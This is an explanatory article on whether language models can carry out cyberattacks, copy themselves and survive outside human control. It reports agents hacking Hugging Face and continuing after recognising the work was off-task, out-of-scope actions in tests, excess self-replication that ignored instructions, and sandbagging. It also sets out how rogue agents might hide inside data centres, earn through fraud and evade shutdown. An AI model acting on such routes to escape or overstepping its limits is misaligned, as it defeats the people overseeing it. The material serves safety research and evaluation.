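# The judgement that language models cannot yet carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves and survive on their own

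## What the judgement says and the terms it uses

Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. From 2023 on, the companies that build these models and the outside groups that test them judged that the models could not attack computer systems unaided, copy themselves to new machines or keep running outside their owners' servers. Many of these companies and groups expected later models to be able to do so. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues made an early version of this judgement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They thought the systems they had tested, which ran on GPT-4 and Claude, were "far from capable" of spreading on their own, but they said their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

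As of December 2026, the evidence is different for each part of that judgement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, that AI agents at OpenAI carried out in July 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that models had copied themselves in simplified tests. There is no public evidence that a model has kept running on its own while people tried to shut it down.

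### Weights, hardware and agents

A model's weights are the numbers learned during its training, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download.

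Running the file is the expensive part. A computer has to use billions of weights for every word it produces, so the weights must be held in fast memory close to the processors. The memory needed depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes. GPT-J, an open-weight model that Kinniment and colleagues asked their agents to install on a rented server, has six billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 12 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. A model with a trillion weights fills 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision and needs a linked group of data-centre processors, each of which costs tens of thousands of dollars. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The processors and memory needed to run a model are called compute.

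Small models need much less hardware. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be months away from replicating on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The hardware obstacle is therefore greatest for the largest models, which also tend to be the most skilled.

A language model alone only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program, called a harness, connects it to tools. Kinniment and colleagues call this program "scaffolding", and theirs worked in a loop. The harness sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The harness executed the action on a separate machine, added the result to the text, and sent the longer text back to the model for its next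 action. The loop continued until the model marked the task as finished or got stuck. A second harness let the model hand subtasks to new instances of itself, each starting with an empty history.

Both harnesses ran GPT-4 but made two different agents, so a test result describes a model and a harness together. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper limit on what the same models could do, because better harnesses, custom tools or further training might produce more dangerous agents. Evaluators usually run an agent inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

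### Three claims that people often run together

The judgement is that language models cannot yet do three things. The first is to break into computer systems without human direction, finding the weaknesses and choosing the steps themselves. The second is to replicate themselves, which means setting up a working copy on another machine, with the weights in place, enough compute to run them and a harness that lets the copy act. The third is to stay in operation while people try to stop them. To do that, the copies would have to pay their bills, replace machines they lose and change plans when one fails.

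A common term in the field, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers copying and much of what survival would take. Kinniment and colleagues define it by four abilities:

- making money, through freelance work or crime for instance
- turning money or other resources into more compute
- installing its own weights and harness on new systems, and improving itself
- noticing that a strategy has failed and adopting another

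The list omits self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues left it out deliberately because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights were leaked or stolen, in which case the model would not need to copy itself out.

An agent that can break into systems cannot necessarily copy itself. It can attack a website while its model runs in the developer's data centre, and the attack ends when the developer turns the model off. The agent may also have no access to its own weights. The agents of 2023 used GPT-4 only by sending text to OpenAI and receiving text back, so full control of the machine they worked on would not have given them the weights.

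A model that can copy itself cannot necessarily survive on its own. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from end to end in Anthropic's tests, but that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. To survive after it starts up, a copy must keep paying its bills and cope with a hosting company closing its account or an owner wiping the machine.

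A model could also replicate or survive without being able to carry out cyberattacks, so each claim needs its own evidence. An open-weight model would not have to break into anything to replicate, since its weights are free to download and compute can be rented. A model might survive for years because a person chose to host it, even if it could neither hack nor copy itself.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

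News coverage in 2026 blurred these differences, mostly by using the word "escape". The newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) led with the attack on Hugging Face. *AI escaped its sandbox* tries to explain the same incident to the writer's friends who had never used an agent and could not picture what had escaped from what.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four types of rogue activity, using the Hugging Face attack as a running example. Sourbut worries that without the distinction people will overreact to some types and grow complacent about others.

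Breaking in means gaining access to a system without authorisation. Sourbut treats it as routine online. Anything on the internet can in principle be broken into, by technical means or by trickery, and attackers sometimes reach even machines kept off the network. Criminals and computer viruses already do trillions of dollars of damage a year, by Sourbut's figure, but defenders keep it largely manageable by finding weaknesses early and repairing them.

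An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment that is supposed to hold it. One incident can include both breaking out and breaking in, because an agent in a sandbox may have to get out before it can get into another system. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes the summer's events this way, with agents breaking out of evaluations and then reaching real systems. An agent that has broken out still depends on weights stored on its developer's servers, and the developer can still stop it.

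Full escape would remove that dependence. The model would have to run on hardware its developer does not control, so this type includes both replication and survival.

Infiltration by an insider needs no outside hardware. AI companies use their own agents for internal work and give them access to internal systems, and the agents might use that access for purposes nobody approved. A related term, "rogue deployment", comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which proposes to classify possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside the developer's systems. Agents running inside avoid the cost of compute, which would be their greatest expense outside, because the company already pays for it, but they have to stay hidden from the people who own the machines.

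Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have both happened, and that full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether a model does something harmful depends on its capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability is what the model can do if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries. Opportunity is whether its circumstances allow it to act, which depends on the tools and networks it can reach and on who is watching.

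*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a similar division in the form of a product. Its subject is scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a developer did not intend:

$$P(\text{unacceptable outcome}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{will})$$

Because the factors are multiplied, the whole risk is small if any one of them is very small. The paper uses the formula to organise reasoning and warns that numbers put into it would probably be badly calibrated. The last factor could be small for two reasons. A scheming model may lack the capability to do damage even when nobody interferes, or it may have the capability but lack the opportunity because safeguards stop it.

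Evaluators can hold one of these fixed to study another. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what their agents could do, regardless of what they were inclined to do, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the run continue. In one run, a simulated phishing attack on a student who had consented, the model refused ten times, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Treating those refusals as inability would have confused the model's propensity with its capability.

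The incidents of 2026 are evidence about the models' propensities as well as their skill. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most of these agents carried on. Their behaviour helps to explain why the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment (the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend), a reaction noted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

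Opportunity is easiest to see when an evaluator grants it. In cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope across 10 of 122 runs, and some of those actions reached real people. Scientific American reported that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. In a sealed sandbox, the same behaviour would have reached nobody but would have been equally good evidence of the agents' inclinations.

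### The inability argument

Developers can present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments for AI into four groups. Developers could argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite its abilities, or, much later, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The researchers expected developers to rely on inability first and to use the other arguments in that order as models improved.

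*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarises the inability argument as the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Clymer and colleagues require that the system be harmless even on unmonitored servers with plenty of compute. A developer who meets that standard does not have to assess propensity or opportunity, which helps because nobody knows how to measure a model's intentions reliably. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) noted that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this kind.

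The argument still appears in newer frameworks, sometimes in a confused form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and supports this by citing the system's training to refuse harmful requests. But refusal training affects a model's propensity to cause harm rather than its ability. In 2023, overseers got past refusals by editing a sentence, so a model that only refuses does not meet the standard.

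A proper inability argument relies on proxy tasks, which any model capable of the harm in question should be able to do. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how a model might cause the harm and designs the tasks accordingly. If the model fails them, even after being trained on them, the team concludes that it could not cause the harm. Lacking a single ability that the harm requires is enough to rule it out. For example, if a model must obtain compute to survive outside the developer's servers, a model that cannot obtain compute cannot survive there, however well it hacks or writes code.

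A component test measures one skill that the larger feat would need. A model may pass a component test for every skill on the list and still fail when it has to use them all in one run, partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred actions without an error. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents proposed plausible plans and completed many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and then used the wrong facts to write a personalised email.

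Failure at one step shows that a model cannot complete the whole task only if certain conditions hold. The first is that the step is necessary, meaning that no other route avoids it. The agents of 2023 often could not open accounts with email providers and other web services, but an agent that needed to rent a server could get round this with a stolen account or a willing person's help. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to be about as good at finding routes as the users and models it stands in for.

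The test must also bring out performance close to the model's best, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. This calls for a strong harness and, where possible, training on worked examples. The paper also asks for some reason to believe that the model is not sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Neither is easy to show, because methods for drawing out ability keep improving after a test is over. Clymer and colleagues also want the inability to last as long as the model is in use, despite any learning or modification.

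An agent's lack of resources such as internet access or money is an especially weak reason for a developer to claim that the agent cannot do some harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a highly autonomous system could acquire such things without anyone intending it to.

RepliBench, a later set of component tests for self-replication, has the same asymmetry. When a model passes every component test, its developer can no longer use the inability argument, but nobody has yet shown that the model can do the whole task. An end-to-end test, in which the agent must complete the whole task in one run, can show that a model can copy itself. To show that it can survive, the test would also need opponents trying to shut the copies down.

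## What surviving outside a company's servers would require

An agent that had left its developer's servers would have to pay its bills and keep running while people tried to switch it off. Wijk (2023), in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, tried to define the point at which an agent could do this. Wijk does threat modelling at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but was giving a personal view.

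Wijk's imagined agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with a machine to work on, internet access, a copy of its own weights and harness, and a modest sum. To cross the threshold, it must combine the abilities that Kinniment and colleagues listed to earn more than its upkeep costs and leave each copy with roughly what the original started with. Otherwise the copies might lack the resources to copy themselves, and copying would stop after a generation or two.

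The agent must adapt to ordinary changes, such as a website it uses closing, banks tightening their checks, or a competitor taking over its line of business. Finally, it has to be "plausibly resilient" to opposition. Wijk settled for plausibility because researchers cannot directly test in a laboratory whether a system would avoid shutdown in practice. Wijk also assumes that an agent able to go from one copy to a few could go on to many, and allows it favourable circumstances wherever a real-world test would be unsafe. These allowances suit a threshold meant to give early warning, but they mean that an agent could cross it and still fail to survive.

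### METR's threat model

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considers how AI agents outside human control could build up a large population. The agents would need a source of model weights, an income, compute, and a way to avoid being shut down. METR assessed these requirements through argument and estimates, and did not test agents on them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but a closed model's weights would have to leak, or a thief or the model itself would have to copy them out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an extra barrier that a rogue frontier model faces but a criminal who deliberately releases a self-replicating open-weight agent does not. The paper adds that a capable system might run a smaller model instead, which would lower the barrier but presumably make the system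 less capable.

To keep running, the agent has to earn enough to pay for its computing. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, reasons that if a suitable processor costs a dollar an hour, the agent has to earn a dollar an hour, continuously and without help. If it earns more, it can spend the surplus on copies that also earn money, and the population grows exponentially until something limits it, which Segerie expected to happen eventually. METR estimated that 5% of the takings from one common kind of email fraud would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

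METR was concerned about populations of agents running on more than 10,000 processors of the H100 class, the Nvidia data-centre chip that many AI companies use. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for a pair of H100s, so 10,000 of them would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year. METR's estimate of what agents could earn from fraud is of the same order of magnitude, but it assumes, for the sake of the estimate, that they would win 5% of an established criminal market.

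To stay ahead of shutdown, the agents would have to spread over many separate sites and keep most of them hidden. METR thought that competent agents could probably do this. It found no decisive barrier at any stage, but its researchers disagreed about whether weak agents would ever reach 10,000 processors. METR also gave testing for this threshold lower priority than other dangers, because the threat depends on many separate conditions all holding, and even then it was unclear whether rogue agents would become important attackers.

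METR found no decisive barrier, meaning that it could describe a plausible way past each obstacle. This does not show that any agent could get past all of them in succession, or how often an agent would fail at a stage and whether it would recover. The finding does weaken a safety case that rests on one obstacle, such as the price of hardware, if the developer has not tested whether that obstacle holds.

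### New copies must outpace removed ones

A rogue population of language models lasts only if it gains working copies at least as fast as it loses them. If defenders remove a tenth of the copies every week, the remaining copies have to replace that tenth every week for as long as the removals continue, so one successful copy is weak evidence that the population would survive.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, write the condition as a population equation borrowed from ecology. For agents that work independently it is:

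$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

Here $N$ is the number of active agents and $\tau$ is the average time an attempt to add more takes. The chance that one agent's attempt succeeds is $q$, a success adds $\kappa$ agents on average, and $\mu$ is the share of existing agents lost in the same period. The population grows when $\kappa q$ is larger than $\mu$ and shrinks when it is smaller. If each success adds two agents and a fifth of the population is lost in each period, the population grows only when each attempt has a better than 10 per cent chance of success.

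An agent counts towards $N$ only if it can help to add others. A copy of the weights on a disk does not count, but an AI system already running elsewhere does if the rogue agents recruit it. Losses include agents that run out of money, lose access to their machines or get caught by defenders.

In this version the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling it doubles both gains and losses. Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the agents cooperate, so that a larger group has a better chance of success. Populations below a critical size now die out, and larger ones grow, even though no individual agent has become more skilled. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

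In one worked example, a laboratory tests 16 cooperating agents and finds that they succeed in 10 per cent of attempts, but they would need to succeed in 20 per cent for their population to grow. If each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, the critical size is about 463 agents. The laboratory would therefore see a shrinking population and miss the danger that a larger one would grow. The critical size is very sensitive to the benefit of cooperation. It would be about 13,400 agents if each doubling cut the chance of failure by about half as much, and about 86 if each doubling cut it by about twice as much.

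Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say it does not establish whether current agents are near such a threshold. They also assume that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows and that victims' computers never become scarce. Both assumptions favour the agents. A larger population would probably attract more attention, and they suggest extending the theory so that the rate of loss depends on population size.

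These rates have to be measured, and the available measurements cover only part of the equation. Air and colleagues found that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and they compare this with a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the experimenters had supplied easy targets with suitable processors and no defences. On the real internet, Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers with such processors that an agent can reach and break into. The time between successful copies could then be far longer than an hour. The ten-day median is also a general figure for detecting intruders, so it doesn't give the rate at which people would remove AI agents once they were looking for them.

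### Rogue deployments inside the developer's systems

An agent could avoid most of these needs by running as a rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centre, where it would not have to move the weights, earn money, rent hardware or pass an identity check. It would still need access to the weights and some processors, but a model that does AI research inside the company may have both for its work. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's 2024 essay on rogue deployments, thought a model with such access might start an unmonitored copy with about twenty lines of simple code.

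The first deployment could be small. Ten processors for an hour might allow thousands of actions in sequence, which the agent could use to look for a way to keep running for longer. Employees could also start an internal deployment, and so could outside hackers who had broken into the company but could not get the weights out.

Shlegeris expected internal deployments to be harder to prevent than theft of the weights. The weights are such a large file that a company can limit how much data leaves its data centre and catch an attempt to steal them, but an internal deployment never moves them outside. An internal deployment is easier to end, however, because the company knows where the data centre is and can switch it all off, though at great expense. An external population might survive discovery by moving elsewhere, while an internal one depends on people not noticing it or hesitating to shut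 the data centre down.

A model that cannot earn money or rent a server may be unable to survive outside the company, but those failures are not evidence that it could not run unmonitored inside. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report considers the internal case, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that agents could have a mundane motive for running unmonitored, because developers reinforce them for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find.

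### Agents that copy only their text

An agent can also copy itself without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, is about agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026. About 50 kilobytes of text, including the agent's instructions and personality, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The harness is free to download, and it calls a model on a company's servers. To make a second agent, the first only has to copy its text files to another server and start the harness there.

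This is much easier than copying a model. The essay compares a megabyte of text, a generous estimate, with a terabyte for the weights of a large model. On a slow home connection, the text would take about a second to upload and the weights about nine days. The new server can be cheap or even free because it does not run the model. By the stricter definition of self-replication, such an agent has not replicated, since no weights have moved. But from outside, the result could look much the same, with more agents following the same instructions on machines that nobody is supervising.

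In eggsyntax's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so overnight using her account. Eggsyntax worries about copies whose owners have stopped paying attention, or that run where no person has direct control. The agents can edit their own text files, so copies would diverge, and those better at spreading would become more common. Eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and thinks it unlikely to threaten human survival.

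An agent that copies only text depends on other companies. The company that supplies the model can refuse the agent's requests, which would stop all the copies using it at once. Hosting companies can close the servers, and payment companies can freeze the funds. When the essay appeared, in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could run agents of this kind for long, so a few companies had strong control over them. Eggsyntax expected that control to weaken as other models, including open-weight ones, became good enough. An agent can switch to a different model, and if it runs an open-weight one on its own hardware, no supplier can cut it off. It would then have to pay for that hardware, an expense it had avoided by copying only text.

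Someone would also have to notice the agent before cutting it off. From outside, it would look like any other small web application that sends requests to a language model, and it may do nothing obviously illegal. Eggsyntax proposes testing whether an agent can keep itself running for a week on a service that is hard to shut down. This would measure persistence separately from copying, but the essay gives no estimate of how many agents would pass.

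### Objections about cost, identity, takedowns and competition

The hardware objection is stronger for large models than for small ones. Air and colleagues tested three small open-weight models that each ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A trillion-weight model, at 2,000 gigabytes, would fill the memory of 25 H100s, which would cost about $550,000 to $880,000 a year at the rental prices above. These costs make it hard for a strong model to multiply, but they would not stop a small model from keeping a few copies running. Agents that broke into other people's machines would pay no rent, and Crawley and Tanaka point out that criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, though Air and colleagues expect that number to grow and capable models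 to get smaller.

Identity checks are an obstacle for an AI agent because it has no legal identity. METR thought that a competent agent could get past basic checks, but this was a judgement, and models later struggled with such checks in the RepliBench tests. Wijk's proposed test of opening a cloud account leaves out the website's defences against bots, so a pass would not have shown that an agent could get past them. Identity checks are also less effective against an agent with a human accomplice. Eggsyntax expects that some people would help for money, out of misguided ideology, or because an agent had persuaded them.

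Criminal networks sometimes return after police and technology companies work together to take them down. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a large malware operation, and made arrests, but within a year Emotet was spreading again. Eggsyntax uses the case to show how hard such networks are to eliminate. However, human criminals ran Emotet, so its return does not show that software could rebuild a network without them.

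A rogue population might also be harder to take down because no one would be in charge of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a self-sustaining population that runs without anyone's authorisation and that no party has the authority to shut down everywhere. The organisation that first deployed the agents can cap their number and spending, but only while it still controls them. Segerie thought society could probably stop early, clumsy versions if they caused enough disruption. For agents that could adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, Segerie's personal estimate was a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. Segerie argued that one hidden copy, or one person who still had the file, would be enough to restart the spread.

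Competition threatens the agents' income. According to one reply to Segerie, companies will run profitable AI agents and rent ever more compute for them. This would push down the price of AI services, or push up the price of compute, until selling the work barely covered the cost of running the model. A rogue agent would then have no money left to pay for copies. Agents would face similar competition in crime, because human criminals can use the same models and also have bank accounts, legal identities and accomplices. The argument applies less to agents that steal compute, since they could undercut rivals who pay for it.

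In another reply to Segerie, the writer accepts that rogue agents might exist but doubts that they would matter. They would live at the fringes of society, constantly evading detection, and to stay relevant they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. Any group that spent a lot of money would also have to fool the police. Unless the rogue agents are superintelligent, the writer sees a greater danger in models that people deliberately deploy in sensitive jobs. This objection is about how much influence rogue agents would have, and a few small ones could still pay for their servers without keeping up with the leading companies.

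## Tests of the separate skills needed for self-replication

Much of the evidence about self-replication comes from tests of individual skills, because researchers cannot responsibly release an agent onto the internet to see whether it spreads. Failures in these tests can be more informative than passes, since an agent that cannot start a copy of itself on a machine the testers provide, with nobody trying to stop it, is unlikely to do so on machines it must find and pay for.

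### Twelve tasks from 2023

Kinniment and colleagues ran their tests at ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. They built four agents. Two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March 2023, one in a simple harness and the other in a harness that could delegate subtasks. The third used a pre-release version of GPT-4 in the delegating harness, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude in a similar one. Each agent had one attempt at each of 12 tasks.

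The researchers chose tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the wild. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate could also do most or all of the 12 tasks, so failing many of them would be evidence that an agent could not replicate. The easier tasks included finding a password in a file system and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. Creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service and installing GPT-J on a rented server took more steps. The researchers considered two tasks, the phishing attack and retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts, nearly as hard as autonomous replication. They supplied the accounts for most tasks so that sign-up problems would not repeatedly stop the agents.

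The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. In one failed task, which tested a basic survival skill, the Claude agent had to make sure its harness would start again within five minutes if the server restarted or the program crashed. It guessed wrongly where the harness was stored and wrote a script without checking. To test the script, it ran a command that would have shut down its own harness if the harness had been on that machine.

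These results are a lower bound on what GPT-4 and Claude could do. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version after OpenAI trained it further to be more helpful and less harmful, but not to replicate. This is some evidence that further training could produce better agents. The agents also had only one attempt at each task, so an agent that could do a task one time in five would usually have failed.

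### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, covers many more skills. The institute started with the goal of a model replicating across the internet and worked backwards, using a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. It divided the goal into four capabilities and kept dividing until each piece was small enough to test, which gave 20 families of tasks. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a figure caption.

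| Domain | What the agent must do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy model weights out of a controlled environment | Move weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or compute | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Start a copy on a network of machines that can then do the same task |
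| Persistence | Keep its access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build software to control a network of machines, following a fixed specification |

The agents worked in a sandbox. Where possible, the institute replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies with simulated versions.

The institute tested seven models. The best had a pass@10 score above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. Many families had variants of different difficulty, and on the hardest variants the same model scored above 50 per cent in 9 of the 20 families.

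The models did best when a website or program had clearly stated requirements. They could navigate cloud providers' sites, choose a server of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the "know your customer" test, a simple version of the identity check used by banks and other financial companies. The agent had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card, and the cards were often crude. The institute expected scores on this test to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since it ran the evaluation.

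The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably, and to get weights past more realistic defences.

### What a pass@10 score means

A model's pass@10 on a task is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. So:

$$\text{pass@}10 = 1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

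A pass@10 of 50 per cent requires a $p$ of about 0.067, so a model can reach it on a task that it fails 93 times in 100. A model that succeeds one time in five has a pass@10 of 89 per cent.

The 7 per cent figure is a minimum because a family's score combines several tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 50 per cent, and its average success rate on a single attempt is also 50 per cent. A pass@10 of 50 per cent is therefore compatible with any single-attempt rate between 7 and 50 per cent, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

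Which measure is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent trying to install software on its own server can start again after a mistake, so its best result in ten attempts may be a fair guide to what it could do. But an agent trying to take weights from a guarded server may get only one attempt before somebody notices. Outside a test, an agent also has to recognise for itself which attempt worked, without an evaluator's scoring to identify it.

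### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Replication requires many steps in one run. If there are ten steps, each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a failure at any step ends the run, the chance of finishing is:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Retries can greatly raise the chance of finishing the whole task. If the agent notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 90 per cent. The difference is larger for steps that succeed only half the time. An agent with one attempt at each of ten such steps would finish about one run in a thousand, but with ten attempts at each it would finish 99 per cent of its runs.

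However, the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. An agent that cannot produce a convincing identity card will probably not produce one by trying again. Suppose that half of the failures at each 90 per cent step would recur however often the agent tried. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate to only 95 per cent for each step and 60 per cent for the whole task.

Success rates on separate steps do not determine how often an agent would complete the full task, because failures at different steps may have a common cause. An agent might misunderstand the machine it is working on in one run out of ten and get every step wrong, but get every step right in the other nine. Each step would then have a 90 per cent success rate, and so would the whole task. If failures at each step were instead independent, an agent with the same 90 per cent scores would complete a ten-step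 task about 35 per cent of the time.

The AI Security Institute does not claim that a model able to do every component task could replicate.

### Scores after April 2025

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores on 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

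These figures are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, so they do not show a fall from the best model's 15 families out of 20. An average of 60 per cent is harder to achieve than a pass@10 of 60 per cent. A model that succeeded in 60 per cent of independent attempts at a task would have a pass@10 above 99.9 per cent.

Models can average well above zero and still all fail at the same step. A model that always solved 7 of the 11 families and never solved the other 4 would average 64 per cent. The institute found a less extreme divide of this kind. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and compute, but still struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep their access to it. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several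 steps in a row undetected.

The third-quarter scores appear to be the latest RepliBench results the institute has published, so they include no model released in 2026. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrated these skills with RepliBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models did well at obtaining compute, but their results on the other skills were less even. The report judged that the systems of the time could not, over long periods and in real environments, combine the abilities needed for a loss of control.

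#### SOCK

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025) describes a smaller set of tests. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for replication and another for persistence. Its five tasks come from the lower part of both scales. An agent had to copy its own code into a folder, start a program, keep a program running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy its code into a neighbouring container (a walled-off environment on the same network).

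Eight models passed 65 per cent of the tests (26 of 40 combinations of model and task). The highest level any model reached on each scale was 2, but the suite has no tasks above that level, so the result doesn't show the models' upper limit. Raizada and colleagues left out tests of obtaining money and compute, which were too complex to simulate.

SOCK is closer to a test of copying a harness than of copying a model. Its tasks involved moving an agent's code, its containers had only 2 gigabytes of memory, and several of the models were closed, with weights the agents could not have reached.

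The results are also hard to read as a ranking of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. Raizada and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were refusals. Their overall score also rewards speed, stealth and low resource use. It multiplies the task scores and takes a root, so one or two very low scores pull it down sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the highest score although it passed only two tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest although it passed all five.

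#### The Shanghai assessments

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested whether agents would copy themselves without being asked. The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. The laboratory told the agent to monitor its own workload and bring it back to a healthy level if it rose too high. It also gave the agent a manual for the cluster and permission to change how the cluster ran. Starting more copies was a sensible solution that human engineers use every day.

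The laboratory tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and gave each of the 21 versions ten trials. Ten versions started at least one new copy in every trial, and three never did. Among the Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, larger models succeeded more often. The model with 7 billion weights never replicated, the 32-billion model did in 40 per cent of trials, and the 72-billion model did every time.

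These high rates are weak evidence that the agents could replicate in the wild. The cluster software handled most of the task, and the agents already had the machines and permissions they needed. For closed models, a new copy was only a harness that called the company's servers, so the agents did not copy any weights.

The test is more informative about propensity. The 72-billion-weight Qwen model made more copies than it needed in all ten trials, while the Claude models never did. The laboratory placed several Qwen models in its "yellow zone", an early-warning category that calls for stronger precautions before release. When the laboratory told the agents not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from replicating in every trial to replicating in none, so an evaluator who saw only the second result might have concluded that it lacked the skill. One of the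 Qwen models still replicated in 90 per cent of trials under the same instruction.

In a February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added an automatic process that kept shutting down copies of the agent's service. It would also shut down any further copies started within the same service. The agent had to notice this and set up a separate service that the process would not shut down.

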